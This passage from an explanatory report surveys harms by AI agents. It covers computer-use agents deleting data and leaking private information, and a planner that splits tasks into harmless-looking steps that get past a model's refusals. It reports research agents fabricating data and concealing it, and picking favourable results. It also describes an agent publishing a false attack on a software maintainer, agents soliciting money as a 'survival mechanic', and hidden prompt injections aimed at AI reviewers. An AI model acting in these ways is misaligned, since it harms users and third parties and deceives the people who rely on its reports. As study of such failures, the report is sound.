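Splitting a task between agents made this worse. Ding and colleagues combined a GPT-5 planner, which broke each job into small steps, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which carried them out on screen. The rate of harm rose from 73.0% for Sonnet alone to 92.7% for the pair. To find out why, they took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out under the planner. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of these tasks when given the original requests again, and in 79.1% when given the planner's steps strung together. A small step such as "type the username" doesn't sound like something to check, even when it is part of a request that does, such as "Log in to the bank and transfer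 funds."

Warnings gave only partial protection. On 50 tasks in which Opus had caused harm every time, a standing instruction to look for harmful actions and refuse them cut the rate of harm to 50%. Sonnet's rate fell only from 98% to 84%.

### Small changes of wording

The OS-BLIND tasks contain a planted hazard. Jones and colleagues use their AutoElicit method to look for harm in ordinary tasks by changing a few words of the request.

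The method starts from tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of how well agents use a computer. A language model studies each task, proposes something that could plausibly go wrong, and rewords the request to make this more likely without asking for it. Other models then judge whether the new wording still sounds like a normal, harmless request. If it does, an agent carries out the request, and another model checks the run for unsafe behaviour. If it finds none, the method revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times.

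In one task, the user wanted a restricted account for remote access to a computer. When the request was reworded slightly, the agent also turned on password login for every account on the machine, which made the whole system easier to break into.

The researchers produced 361 starting points from 66 tasks. For Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's Operator, they kept only tasks in which five runs with the original wording had caused no harm. The method then found a harmful version for 72.5% of Haiku's starting points in operating system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. For Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. Most of the harm was of low or medium severity, but about one in ten of Haiku's starting points led to harm that the evaluating model rated high or critical.

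Claude 4.5 Opus did worst, with harm in about 86% of 120 sampled starting points, although it had been the safest model on OS-BLIND. Part of the gap may come from how the tasks were selected, since the researchers did not screen Opus's tasks for harm under the original wording. The tests also differ, because a better reasoner can pick up clues that a login page is fake but has no such clues when it interprets a request too broadly. A capable agent is also better at carrying out the whole of its mistaken plan.

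Jones and colleagues then grouped the successful wordings by the kind of failure they caused. Vague requests to clean up repeatedly led agents to delete too much. More generally, agents did not reliably preserve data, limit changes to the relevant part of the system or use the fewest permissions possible unless the user told them to. The deletions that users reported in 2026 closely match this pattern.

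### How realistic the tests are

Neither test measures how often agents do harm in daily use, because both use only situations chosen to produce harm. If one everyday task in a thousand contained a hazard like those in OS-BLIND, an agent that did harm in 40% of those tasks would do harm in one of every 2,500 tasks overall. The actual rate depends on how common such hazards are in everyday tasks, which nobody has measured.

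OS-BLIND's scoring also makes the rates look high. Each agent tried each task three times, and a task counted as harmful if any of the three runs caused harm. Opus caused harm at least once in 144 tasks but in all three runs for only 89. Its rate for a single attempt is therefore between 36% and 42%, below the published 48%.

More than half of the tasks involve a trap set by a third party, such as a fake pop-up whose text a model tailored to the agent's current task. The user is innocent in these tasks, but they resemble prompt injection more than the PocketOS deletion. Some of the harms are also debatable, such as writing a strategy guide for a betting site, which is legal in many countries. The 141 tasks in which the agent itself causes the harm are a better guide to ordinary accidents, and the rates on those were 62.4% for Sonnet and 40.4% for Opus.

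AutoElicit has a different weakness because it searches for failures. Between 69% and 86% of its successes needed at least one revision after the first rewording, so a user would not have come up with most of the harmful wordings by chance. Human reviewers also confirmed only 79.5% of the harmful runs they checked. But many of the wordings also caused harm with other agents. When the researchers gave 117 confirmed ones to seven other agents, three times each, between 35% and 54% caused harm at least once. And a product with millions of users will receive many unusual wordings.

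A more serious limitation is the age of the models tested. OS-BLIND's strongest agents were from the 2025 Claude 4.5 generation. Jones and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, on 60 of their most dangerous starting points. It caused harm in 80% of those on the operating system and 70% of those with several applications, though these figures had received only a preliminary human check. Results from these older models are weak evidence of how often current models cause harm. The reports about Opus 5 show that such accidents still happen, but not whether they have become rarer.

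### Purchases, private data and deliberate misuse

Most of the reports are about deleted files, but an agent with access to a user's accounts can do other damage. It can buy the wrong thing with a stored card, as in the case of the Lisbon ticket. A backup can't undo the purchase, and the user gets the money back only if the seller or the bank agrees.

An agent can expose any private data that is on the screen or in a file it opens. An agent that works from screenshots captures everything in view, including bank balances or messages unrelated to the task. In the OS-BLIND tasks on data leaks, the user made an ordinary request, and the agent could have prevented the leak by checking what it was about to send. Unlike a password, a customer's medical history cannot be replaced after it leaks.

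To compare accidents with deliberate misuse, Ding and colleagues rewrote their innocent requests as openly malicious ones, and the rate of harm fell substantially for the Claude models. However, the experiment with the planner suggests that a person could get around these models' refusals by breaking a harmful job into steps that each look harmless, as the planner did by accident.

### Who is harmed, how fast, and what comes back

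Accidents with computer-use agents first hurt the person who gave the instruction, or that person's employer, because the agent works with their files and accounts. They can soon also hurt others who did not choose to use an agent. For example, rental companies lost access to their bookings because PocketOS, one of their suppliers, had used one.

The damage happens within seconds or minutes. People usually notice a missing database or syllabus quickly, at the latest when they next need it. A changed setting is easier to miss. In the remote-access task, everything would have seemed to work, and the owner might have learned about the password login only after a break-in.

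Undoing a deletion depends on having a copy that the agent could not delete. Baude had one at Dropbox. The developer's only record of earlier versions was inside the project that the script was deleting. PocketOS had backups, but the token that gave access to the database also allowed the backups to be deleted.

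## Agents that carry out scientific research

A research agent mostly produces claims, and a false claim causes no visible damage when it first appears. The owner of a deleted database usually notices within hours, but an invented measurement can stay in a paper for years and look like any other number. Agents can also write papers quickly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites FARS, an automated research system that completed 100 papers in 228 hours without human intervention, at an average cost of $1,040 each. A paper by an earlier system, Zochi, passed peer review at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology.

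Suppose a health agency asks an agent whether a dietary supplement improves memory. The agent reads earlier studies, chooses a hypothesis, runs an experiment, analyses the results and writes a paper, which scientists or other models then review. The process can go wrong at any stage, and a mistake at one stage usually carries over into the next.

### Reading and choosing a question

Agents may cite papers that do not exist. Yang and colleagues point to an analysis of 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. Software can check whether a cited paper exists, but a misreading of a real paper is harder to catch, because someone has to open the paper to find, for example, that a supplement helped only people with a vitamin deficiency. Agents can also present an old idea as new. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026)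 examined 24 research systems and found that only 38% reported any method for checking novelty.

The agent then proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it. Someone should reject weak designs before they use up time and money. To test whether models could do this, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, started from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference. They kept 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed on whether the methods were sound, and left out those with middling scores. They then removed the results and asked 12 models to judge each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments.

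| Average of 12 models | Ordinary instructions | Told to reject unless clearly strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Difference | 17.8 points | 16.3 points |

The strict instructions made the models approve fewer proposals, both sound and weak, but did not make them better at telling the two apart. With ordinary instructions, an average model would approve about 339 weak proposals and 588 sound ones. Weak designs would make up 37% of the approved proposals, compared with 42% of the original set, so the filtering would help very little. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals and keeping 66% of the sound ones.

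The conference reviewers had seen each paper's results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the designs that these researchers judged weak. The study covers only machine learning, and newer models may be better judges.

Other tests suggest that newer models still have trouble with hypotheses. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) asked agents to propose the mechanism behind a set of observations. The best agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.7 points below the reference hypotheses on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to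 pick better questions.

### Running the experiment

An agent that experiments honestly can still miss the answer if it measures in the wrong places. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to discover a law in a simulated system with three variables. When its early measurements missed a narrow peak, a smooth curve simpler than the true law fitted all the data, so nothing prompted the model to look further. It found the right law in all ten trials where it took at least three measurements across the relevant region.

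Agents can also choose experiments that make their methods look good. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that write complete papers. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen it in training.

The researchers offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty under meaningless names and asked it to choose four for its experiments. In one version, the prompt also gave the best existing score on each dataset, which revealed the easy ones. The AI Scientist v2 then made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the prompt gave no scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, which is a poor way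 to choose but does not favour easy datasets.

Luo and colleagues also checked for data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training and inflates a method's score. They secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a method that had not trained on those labels should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. Neither system had used the test data during training. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and in four of those it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Its papers sometimes did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

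### Making up missing results

Yang and colleagues tested what agents do when the data they need do not exist. They wrote 33 research tasks with hidden obstacles that made honest completion impossible, such as a data file with column headings but no data. The only correct response was to stop and explain the problem.

When seven models were tested on 33 scientific research tasks each, 15.6% of the 231 runs ended in outright misconduct. Another 18.6% involved poor methods but no misconduct, so 34.2% of runs had a problem. Kimi 2.5 Pro committed misconduct in 12 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one. In Claude's case, the task supplied an empty table of sensor readings. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file.

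The agents' instructions forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. To measure the effect of these restrictions, the researchers ran three tasks with missing data three times on each model, both with and without the restrictions.

| Outcome | With pressure (63 runs) | Without pressure (63 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Made up data | 36 | 35 |
| Made up data and concealed it | 13 | 2 |

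Removing the pressure made agents much more honest about inventing data but hardly less likely to do it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a model for finishing tasks. They also state that every model made up data in all three tasks, but their counts contradict this.

All 33 tasks were traps, so the results do not show how often agents invent data in ordinary research. Each of the 11 kinds of trap had only three tasks. The researchers labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well they agreed.

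### Running many analyses and reporting one

An agent can produce a false finding from real data without inventing anything. Suppose the supplement has no effect on memory. The agent compares people who took it with people who did not, using 20 different memory tests, and accepts a result at the 5% level. This means that when there is no real effect, each comparison has a 5% chance of appearing to show one. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one produces a "finding" is

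1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

If an agent runs 100 independent comparisons at the 5% significance threshold and no real effects exist, the chance that at least one comparison appears significant is more than 99%. Analyses of the same people usually overlap, which lowers this chance somewhat, but an agent can run hundreds of them with little effort. A paper that reports only the significant comparison looks the same as one whose author planned that comparison from the start.

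Statisticians can correct for multiple comparisons by setting a stricter threshold. With a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20 comparisons, the overall chance of a false finding falls back to about 5%. But a reader can make this correction only if the paper states how many comparisons the agent ran. Repeating the successful comparison on new people is safer, because a false finding would have only a 5% chance of passing again.

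Luo and colleagues found that both systems they tested run several experiments and then have a model choose which to develop or report. The researchers collected sets of five experiments and ranked them by their scores on training and validation data, which a researcher may legitimately use to compare methods. They then swapped the test scores so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test result. The swap should not affect a fair selection, because the test set is for the final evaluation only.

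| Share of 200 trials | Normal test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best experiment | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst experiment | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst experiment | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The fault lies mainly in the scaffold, which shows the test scores to the model that makes the selection. Developers could fix it by withholding those scores. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only the more flattering of two accuracy measures. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first.

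In other cases, an agent noticed a problem in its analysis and carried on. Yang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro sales data from a company that had set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales. High sales therefore led to more advertising the next month, which made it hard to tell how much advertising raised sales. Gemini noted the problem, used a method that did not solve it and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Kimi found a jump in flame-speed measurements that contradicted basic physics. It presented the jump as evidence of two distinct kinds of combustion without ever considering a measurement error.

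Some newer systems check for such failures while they run. In *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google's cloud research group, an auditor discards results that came from reward hacking or from doing the wrong task. If the code tested a different idea from the one proposed, the auditor rewrites the idea to match the code. This keeps the system's records accurate, but a final paper would also have to disclose the change. Otherwise, readers could mistake an explanation written after the experiment for a prediction made before it.

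### Writing and reviewing the paper

A well-written paper can hide all of these failures. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5 lacked the key it needed to use an outside service. It made up a reply from the service, with a message number and usage figures, and analysed it as if it were real. Other agents admitted a limitation in one section but left the unsupported results and recommendations unchanged elsewhere in the report.

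Luo and colleagues tested how well a reviewer can detect flaws in a research project from its paper alone. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, and planted some of the flaws themselves. A language model acting as auditor judged 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, which is about chance. Given the code and run logs, it judged 74% correctly.

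Even with the better result, reviewers would have a lot of extra work, because the auditor detected 78% of flaws but also flagged 30% of projects without flaws. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a flaw, it would flag 78 of them and 270 sound papers. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current model would probably do better. But reviewers often lack the records they need. Of the 24 systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% released their code, but only 38% released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

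Prompt injection can also mislead reviewers who use language models. Some human authors have hidden messages in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI, and Luo and colleagues cite evidence that this works quite well. They did not test whether research agents would hide such messages too. But if an agent's reward in training depended on a model's review, a hidden message that worked on the model would earn the agent a high score.

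### The verification gap

Agents can often produce results much faster than people can check them. FARS took nine and a half days to produce its 100 papers. If a careful review takes one working day, a single reviewer would need 20 working weeks to check them all. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, distinguish this lack of time from a lack of understanding. A researcher may have time to read an analysis but lack the expertise to find its flaw, and the AI's clear explanation may make them overconfident.

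The best survey evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included 637 scientists. On average, they reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% reported a shrinking one. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 44% also reported that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

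Scientists spend part of the time that AI saves them checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that, in a survey, 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. It also covered all kinds of AI in research, so it doesn't show how much of the saved time goes to checking agents that work alone, although these agents leave more to check afterwards.

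A backlog of untested hypotheses can be useful, since a laboratory can test the most promising first. It becomes harmful if people start treating the hypotheses as results, and many researchers have an incentive to publish quickly. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, but only 22% of those in the United States expected the tools to improve the quality of their work.

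Scientists' chatbot records give some idea of how closely they supervise AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when a request required greater expertise. They may also have carefully checked the responses to the other two-thirds outside the chat, which the messages wouldn't show.

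### Where a computer can do the checking

In mathematics, the gap can almost disappear, because an agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and an ordinary program can then check every step. The program rejects an invalid step however persuasive the argument sounds, and whether the agent made an honest mistake or was trying to cheat.

The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. No person could have read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that they certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. People still had to confirm that the formal statement, a tiny part of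 the code, expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

Software is harder to verify because a program can pass its tests and still fail in situations they don't cover. Agents can also exploit gaps in the tests, as the reward-hacking cases show.

To find out whether a protein does what an agent predicted, someone has to make it and test it in a living system, because biology has no equivalent of a proof checker. That takes time and money, and the result may depend on the particular cells used or on an unnoticed error in the laboratory. Social scientists often can't run the decisive experiment. Nobody can rerun last year's economy with a different interest rate, so researchers have to infer the effect from data in which many other things changed too. A program can check such a study's arithmetic, but not whether the comparison was fair.

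Physical experiments can also leave a result in doubt. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later analysis questioned whether it had identified its products correctly. A laboratory may therefore need independent checks on its measurements as well as on the agent's ideas.

### Dangerous knowledge and physical laboratories

Some research is dangerous if it succeeds. A chatbot can explain a hazardous experiment, but the person asking still has to get the materials, carry out the work and troubleshoot any failures. An agent with the right tools could plan the work, order supplies, send instructions to laboratory equipment and use each result to improve the next attempt. It might replace some of the practical skill that people need to cause harm with dangerous knowledge.

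AI agents can already do parts of legitimate scientific research. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Coscientist, which researched, designed and carried out a chemical reaction. Robin, a biomedical system, proposed a new therapeutic use for an existing drug, while human researchers did the laboratory work.

Biological evaluations suggest that practical skill has been a barrier. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices, found no significant benefit from access to language models in a real laboratory. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those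 with access and 6.6% of those with just the internet. Both studies are weak evidence about how much a current agent could help someone with harmful intentions, because newer models have overtaken the ones they used and neither tested an agent that controlled equipment.

As in the computer-use tests with a planner, safeguards that look for harmful requests may miss a dangerous project once an agent splits it into small steps, such as ordering a common chemical.

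Agents that use laboratory equipment could also cause accidents. Yang and colleagues asked Kimi to turn an incomplete notebook into a standard procedure for making copper nanoparticles. The notebook marked several details as missing. Kimi filled them in, including a centrifuge speed and a solvent, and said they came from a comparison with published literature, which it had never made. The researchers warn that a wrong temperature in such a procedure could cause an accident. Unless someone had programmed a limit, a robot would follow an odd value that an experienced technician might question.

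For now, the limits of automated laboratories also reduce this risk. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that these laboratories are mostly restricted to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories are also often too expensive.

### Agents that do AI research

AI companies also use agents to improve AI itself. The results can go straight into the next model, which may then do more of the research. The agents work close to the company's code, training runs and safety tests. Outsiders can seldom review results the company keeps private.

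*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, which is only part of scientific research. It has eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or last up to 120 hours.

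Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed about 43% of the experimental computing time to reach the same score. The model was probably more efficient than the best of these experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Its average cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts'.

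Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if scores rise slowly with extra computing time, because a small improvement in the score then counts as a large gain in efficiency. The steady growth in final scores is therefore a reason not to treat the three-month doubling as a measure of the overall pace of AI research.

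In TasteVal, a person has already chosen the problem and a score measures how well the model did. Much safety research has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two safety proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

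Together, these benchmarks suggest that agents may speed up work with measurable goals, such as making models more capable, before they can reliably judge which safety research is worth doing. A company could then develop stronger models faster than it learns to control them. The evidence for this imbalance is still thin, because the two benchmarks used different models and different kinds of judgment.

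Ordinary research failures can also weaken safety measures. Suppose an agent develops 200 versions of a filter against prompt injection, each of which actually catches 90% of attacks. If their results on a test of 1,000 attacks vary independently, the best version will score about 92.6% by luck alone. A company that selects that version and reports its score will think the filter misses 7.4% of attacks when it misses 10%. This error can occur even if the agent doesn't cheat, and testing the selected version on new attacks would expose it.

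### How false results spread

A false result often harms other researchers first, because they waste time trying to build on it. It may then affect people who have never heard of the agent or the paper. A review of studies on the supplement might include the false finding, and a health agency might recommend the product based on that review. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, published in the *Hastings Center Report*, warns of poor policy decisions based on erroneous AI work and of gaps in responsibility when research goes wrong.

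Errors in agents' research may go unnoticed for years. To find them, someone has to repeat the experiment or examine the original data, and most scientists have more to gain from new work. A machine failure might reveal a mistaken maintenance schedule, but if a study wrongly reports that a supplement has a small effect, its disagreement with other studies could look like ordinary variation. If many agents use the same model, they may also repeat the same mistake, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

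Retracting a paper does not automatically correct the reviews, guidelines and later studies that relied on it. Agents may keep citing old copies, and models trained on the paper's claims may keep repeating them. Some effects cannot be undone, such as years spent on the wrong treatment or a patient's exposure to an ineffective drug.

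## Agents that post and message among people

An agent on a social platform reaches people directly, whereas a false research paper usually has to get past a reviewer or an editor before it reaches the public.

Suppose the maker of the memory supplement gives an agent an account on a social network and asks it to win customers. An older automated account, or bot, would post the same advertisements on a schedule. The agent writes as Ruth, a retired teacher who worries about forgetting names, and keeps notes so that her story stays consistent. Every few hours, the scaffold restarts the loop, and the agent reads the replies, answers questions, checks which posts sold the most bottles and writes more like them. If posts about dementia sell three times as many bottles as posts about vitamins, the account may post about little except dementia within weeks.

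Some older systems also learned from feedback, such as the ad-buying platforms and trading bots that Tang and Saadé mention in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (2026), a white paper from the Institute for Security and Technology. But people fixed those systems' goals and possible actions in advance, so an observer could mostly work out how they might fail. The supplement agent might also spread a rumour about a competitor or write to a journalist, and its owner can't list every such action in advance.

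Responsibility for Ruth depends on whether the company or its agent invented her. The company may have deliberately used the agent to deceive people by inventing her, or it may have asked only for sales, a legitimate goal, and the agent made her up to meet it. Social networks also run their own agents, which can fail in front of millions of people.

### Botnets and swarms

A botnet on a social network is a group of fake accounts controlled by one operator. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a 2023 paper by Yang and Menczer of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, describes one with more than a thousand Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write their posts. The accounts used stolen pictures, replied to one another and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. Software for detecting AI-written text could not tell them from human accounts, but their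 coordinated behaviour exposed them. Some had also posted ChatGPT's stock refusals by mistake, so a more careful operator might have escaped notice.

Menczer is also one of 22 researchers who warned in the journal Science in 2026 that agents could make such networks much harder to detect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), the authors' version of that article, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so a swarm can evade them by giving each account its own slang, interests and posting times.

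The main danger that Schroeder and colleagues describe is a false impression of agreement. Suppose a reviewer is twice as likely to praise a supplement that works as one that doesn't. Five independent good reviews should then multiply a reader's odds that the supplement works by 2^5, or 32. Five good reviews from a swarm that would praise the supplement whether or not it works should not change those odds, but the reader cannot tell them from independent ones.

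Earlier operations give some reason to doubt that this would work on a large scale. Schroeder and colleagues cite research finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the material in Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Agents would be cheaper than the paid staff who ran that campaign and could work around the clock, but posting more to the same 1% would achieve little. The researchers expect agents to also reach a wider audience, by mapping social networks and tailoring messages to each community.

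A swarm can also do harm without persuading anyone. It could drive a journalist off a platform with thousands of abusive messages, or fill the web with false articles that later models are trained on. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional, and there is still little evidence of full swarms in use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, describes swarms' capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched".

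### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. Willison recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

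In a series of posts called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions. He had also reserved this task for beginners to learn from. The agent's post about him was about 1,100 words long and combined research into his background with false claims.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, as did the agent that tried to delete Summer Yue's emails. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and the operator had told it to answer comments without asking first. The operator said they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. When criticism arrived, they told the agent only "you should act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

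The file describing the agent's personality contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one line read "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a network for agents, where it may have picked up some of its attitudes.

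Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Over 59 hours of continuous activity, the agent's research and long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them by hand. But there is no public record of what the operator told it during that time, and the operator has a reason to play down their role.

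Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the victim, because personal attacks now take little effort either way. The degree of autonomy matters more for prevention. If the agent acted alone, requiring the operator to approve each post could have stopped the attack. If the operator ordered it, that requirement would have been useless, and only a refusal by the model or action by the platform would have helped.

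The operator had put the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could harm him with only permission to publish.

The attack partly worked. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The news site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

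### Agents that write to strangers

Agents can burden strangers even when they are polite and admit to being AI. In September 2026, journalists and academics complained of emails from agents on iLands, a platform where people create agents that then try to earn money. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, counted about 40 in roughly a week. Most asked for a donation or offered paid work. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), freelance writer Ernie Smith describes more than a dozen emails in three days from agents offering to do his own kind of research for about $25.

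The platform's design gave them a reason to ask. The founder, Kaixin Tang, said in a statement reproduced by Smith (2026) that each agent pays for its computing with credits worth about a tenth of a cent each. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 credits and spend about 230 a day on average, so without income they run out after 13 to 43 days. An agent that runs out enters a recoverable state called "Deep Rest".

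Some of the agents used this to their advantage. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun that described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child.

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". That is plausible, because agents can flood someone's inbox without coordinating. iLands had more than 27,000 agents. If each sent one email a week to someone on the same list of 1,000 prominent people, each person would receive 27 a week on average, even though each message could seem reasonable on its own. iLands has added an unsubscribe link, which leaves recipients to stop the emails themselves. Tang also said that the company was considering limits on how often its agents together can contact one person, which would address the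 cause.

At the end of August, Szell (2026), of the Mastodon server datasci.social, reported that AI bots had increased attempted sign-ups there by more than 1,000% within weeks. The server introduced a rule that only people may join, although Szell expected the bots to ignore it. Szell did not identify who ran the bots.

### Training a model to please an audience

The supplement agent learns which posts sell by reading its results. A developer could go further and train the model itself on audience reactions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this affects a model's honesty.

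The researchers used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: advertising products, writing statements for election candidates and turning news articles into social media posts. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing versions. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members, who explained their reactions and chose a favourite. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's reasons, and models trained this way won more comparisons on average.

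The table shows how often GPT-4o found problems in messages about new products, candidates and articles, before training and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in a campaign statement | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign statement | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
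| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. This is similar to reward hacking, because the audience rewarded appealing posts whether or not they were accurate.

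El and Zou's most striking result is that training Qwen for popularity on social media increased its disinformation by 188.6% for a 7.5% gain in engagement. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of its posts, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test of 1,024 articles. The 7.5% gain means that the trained model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model's, where an even contest would give 50%. Training for popularity does not always make a model less honest, since Llama also became more popular on social media but produced less disinformation.

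The audience was another model, and real people might have punished the false posts or rewarded them more. People who were shown pairs of Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. This suggests the gain in appeal carries over to people, but the comparison did not test whether the false claims attracted them. Both models are also much weaker than current ones.

### Grok's public failures

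Grok, the model built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X, which has the same owner. It mostly replies when a user tags it, so it has less freedom than the agent that attacked Shambaugh, but nobody reviews its replies before they appear.

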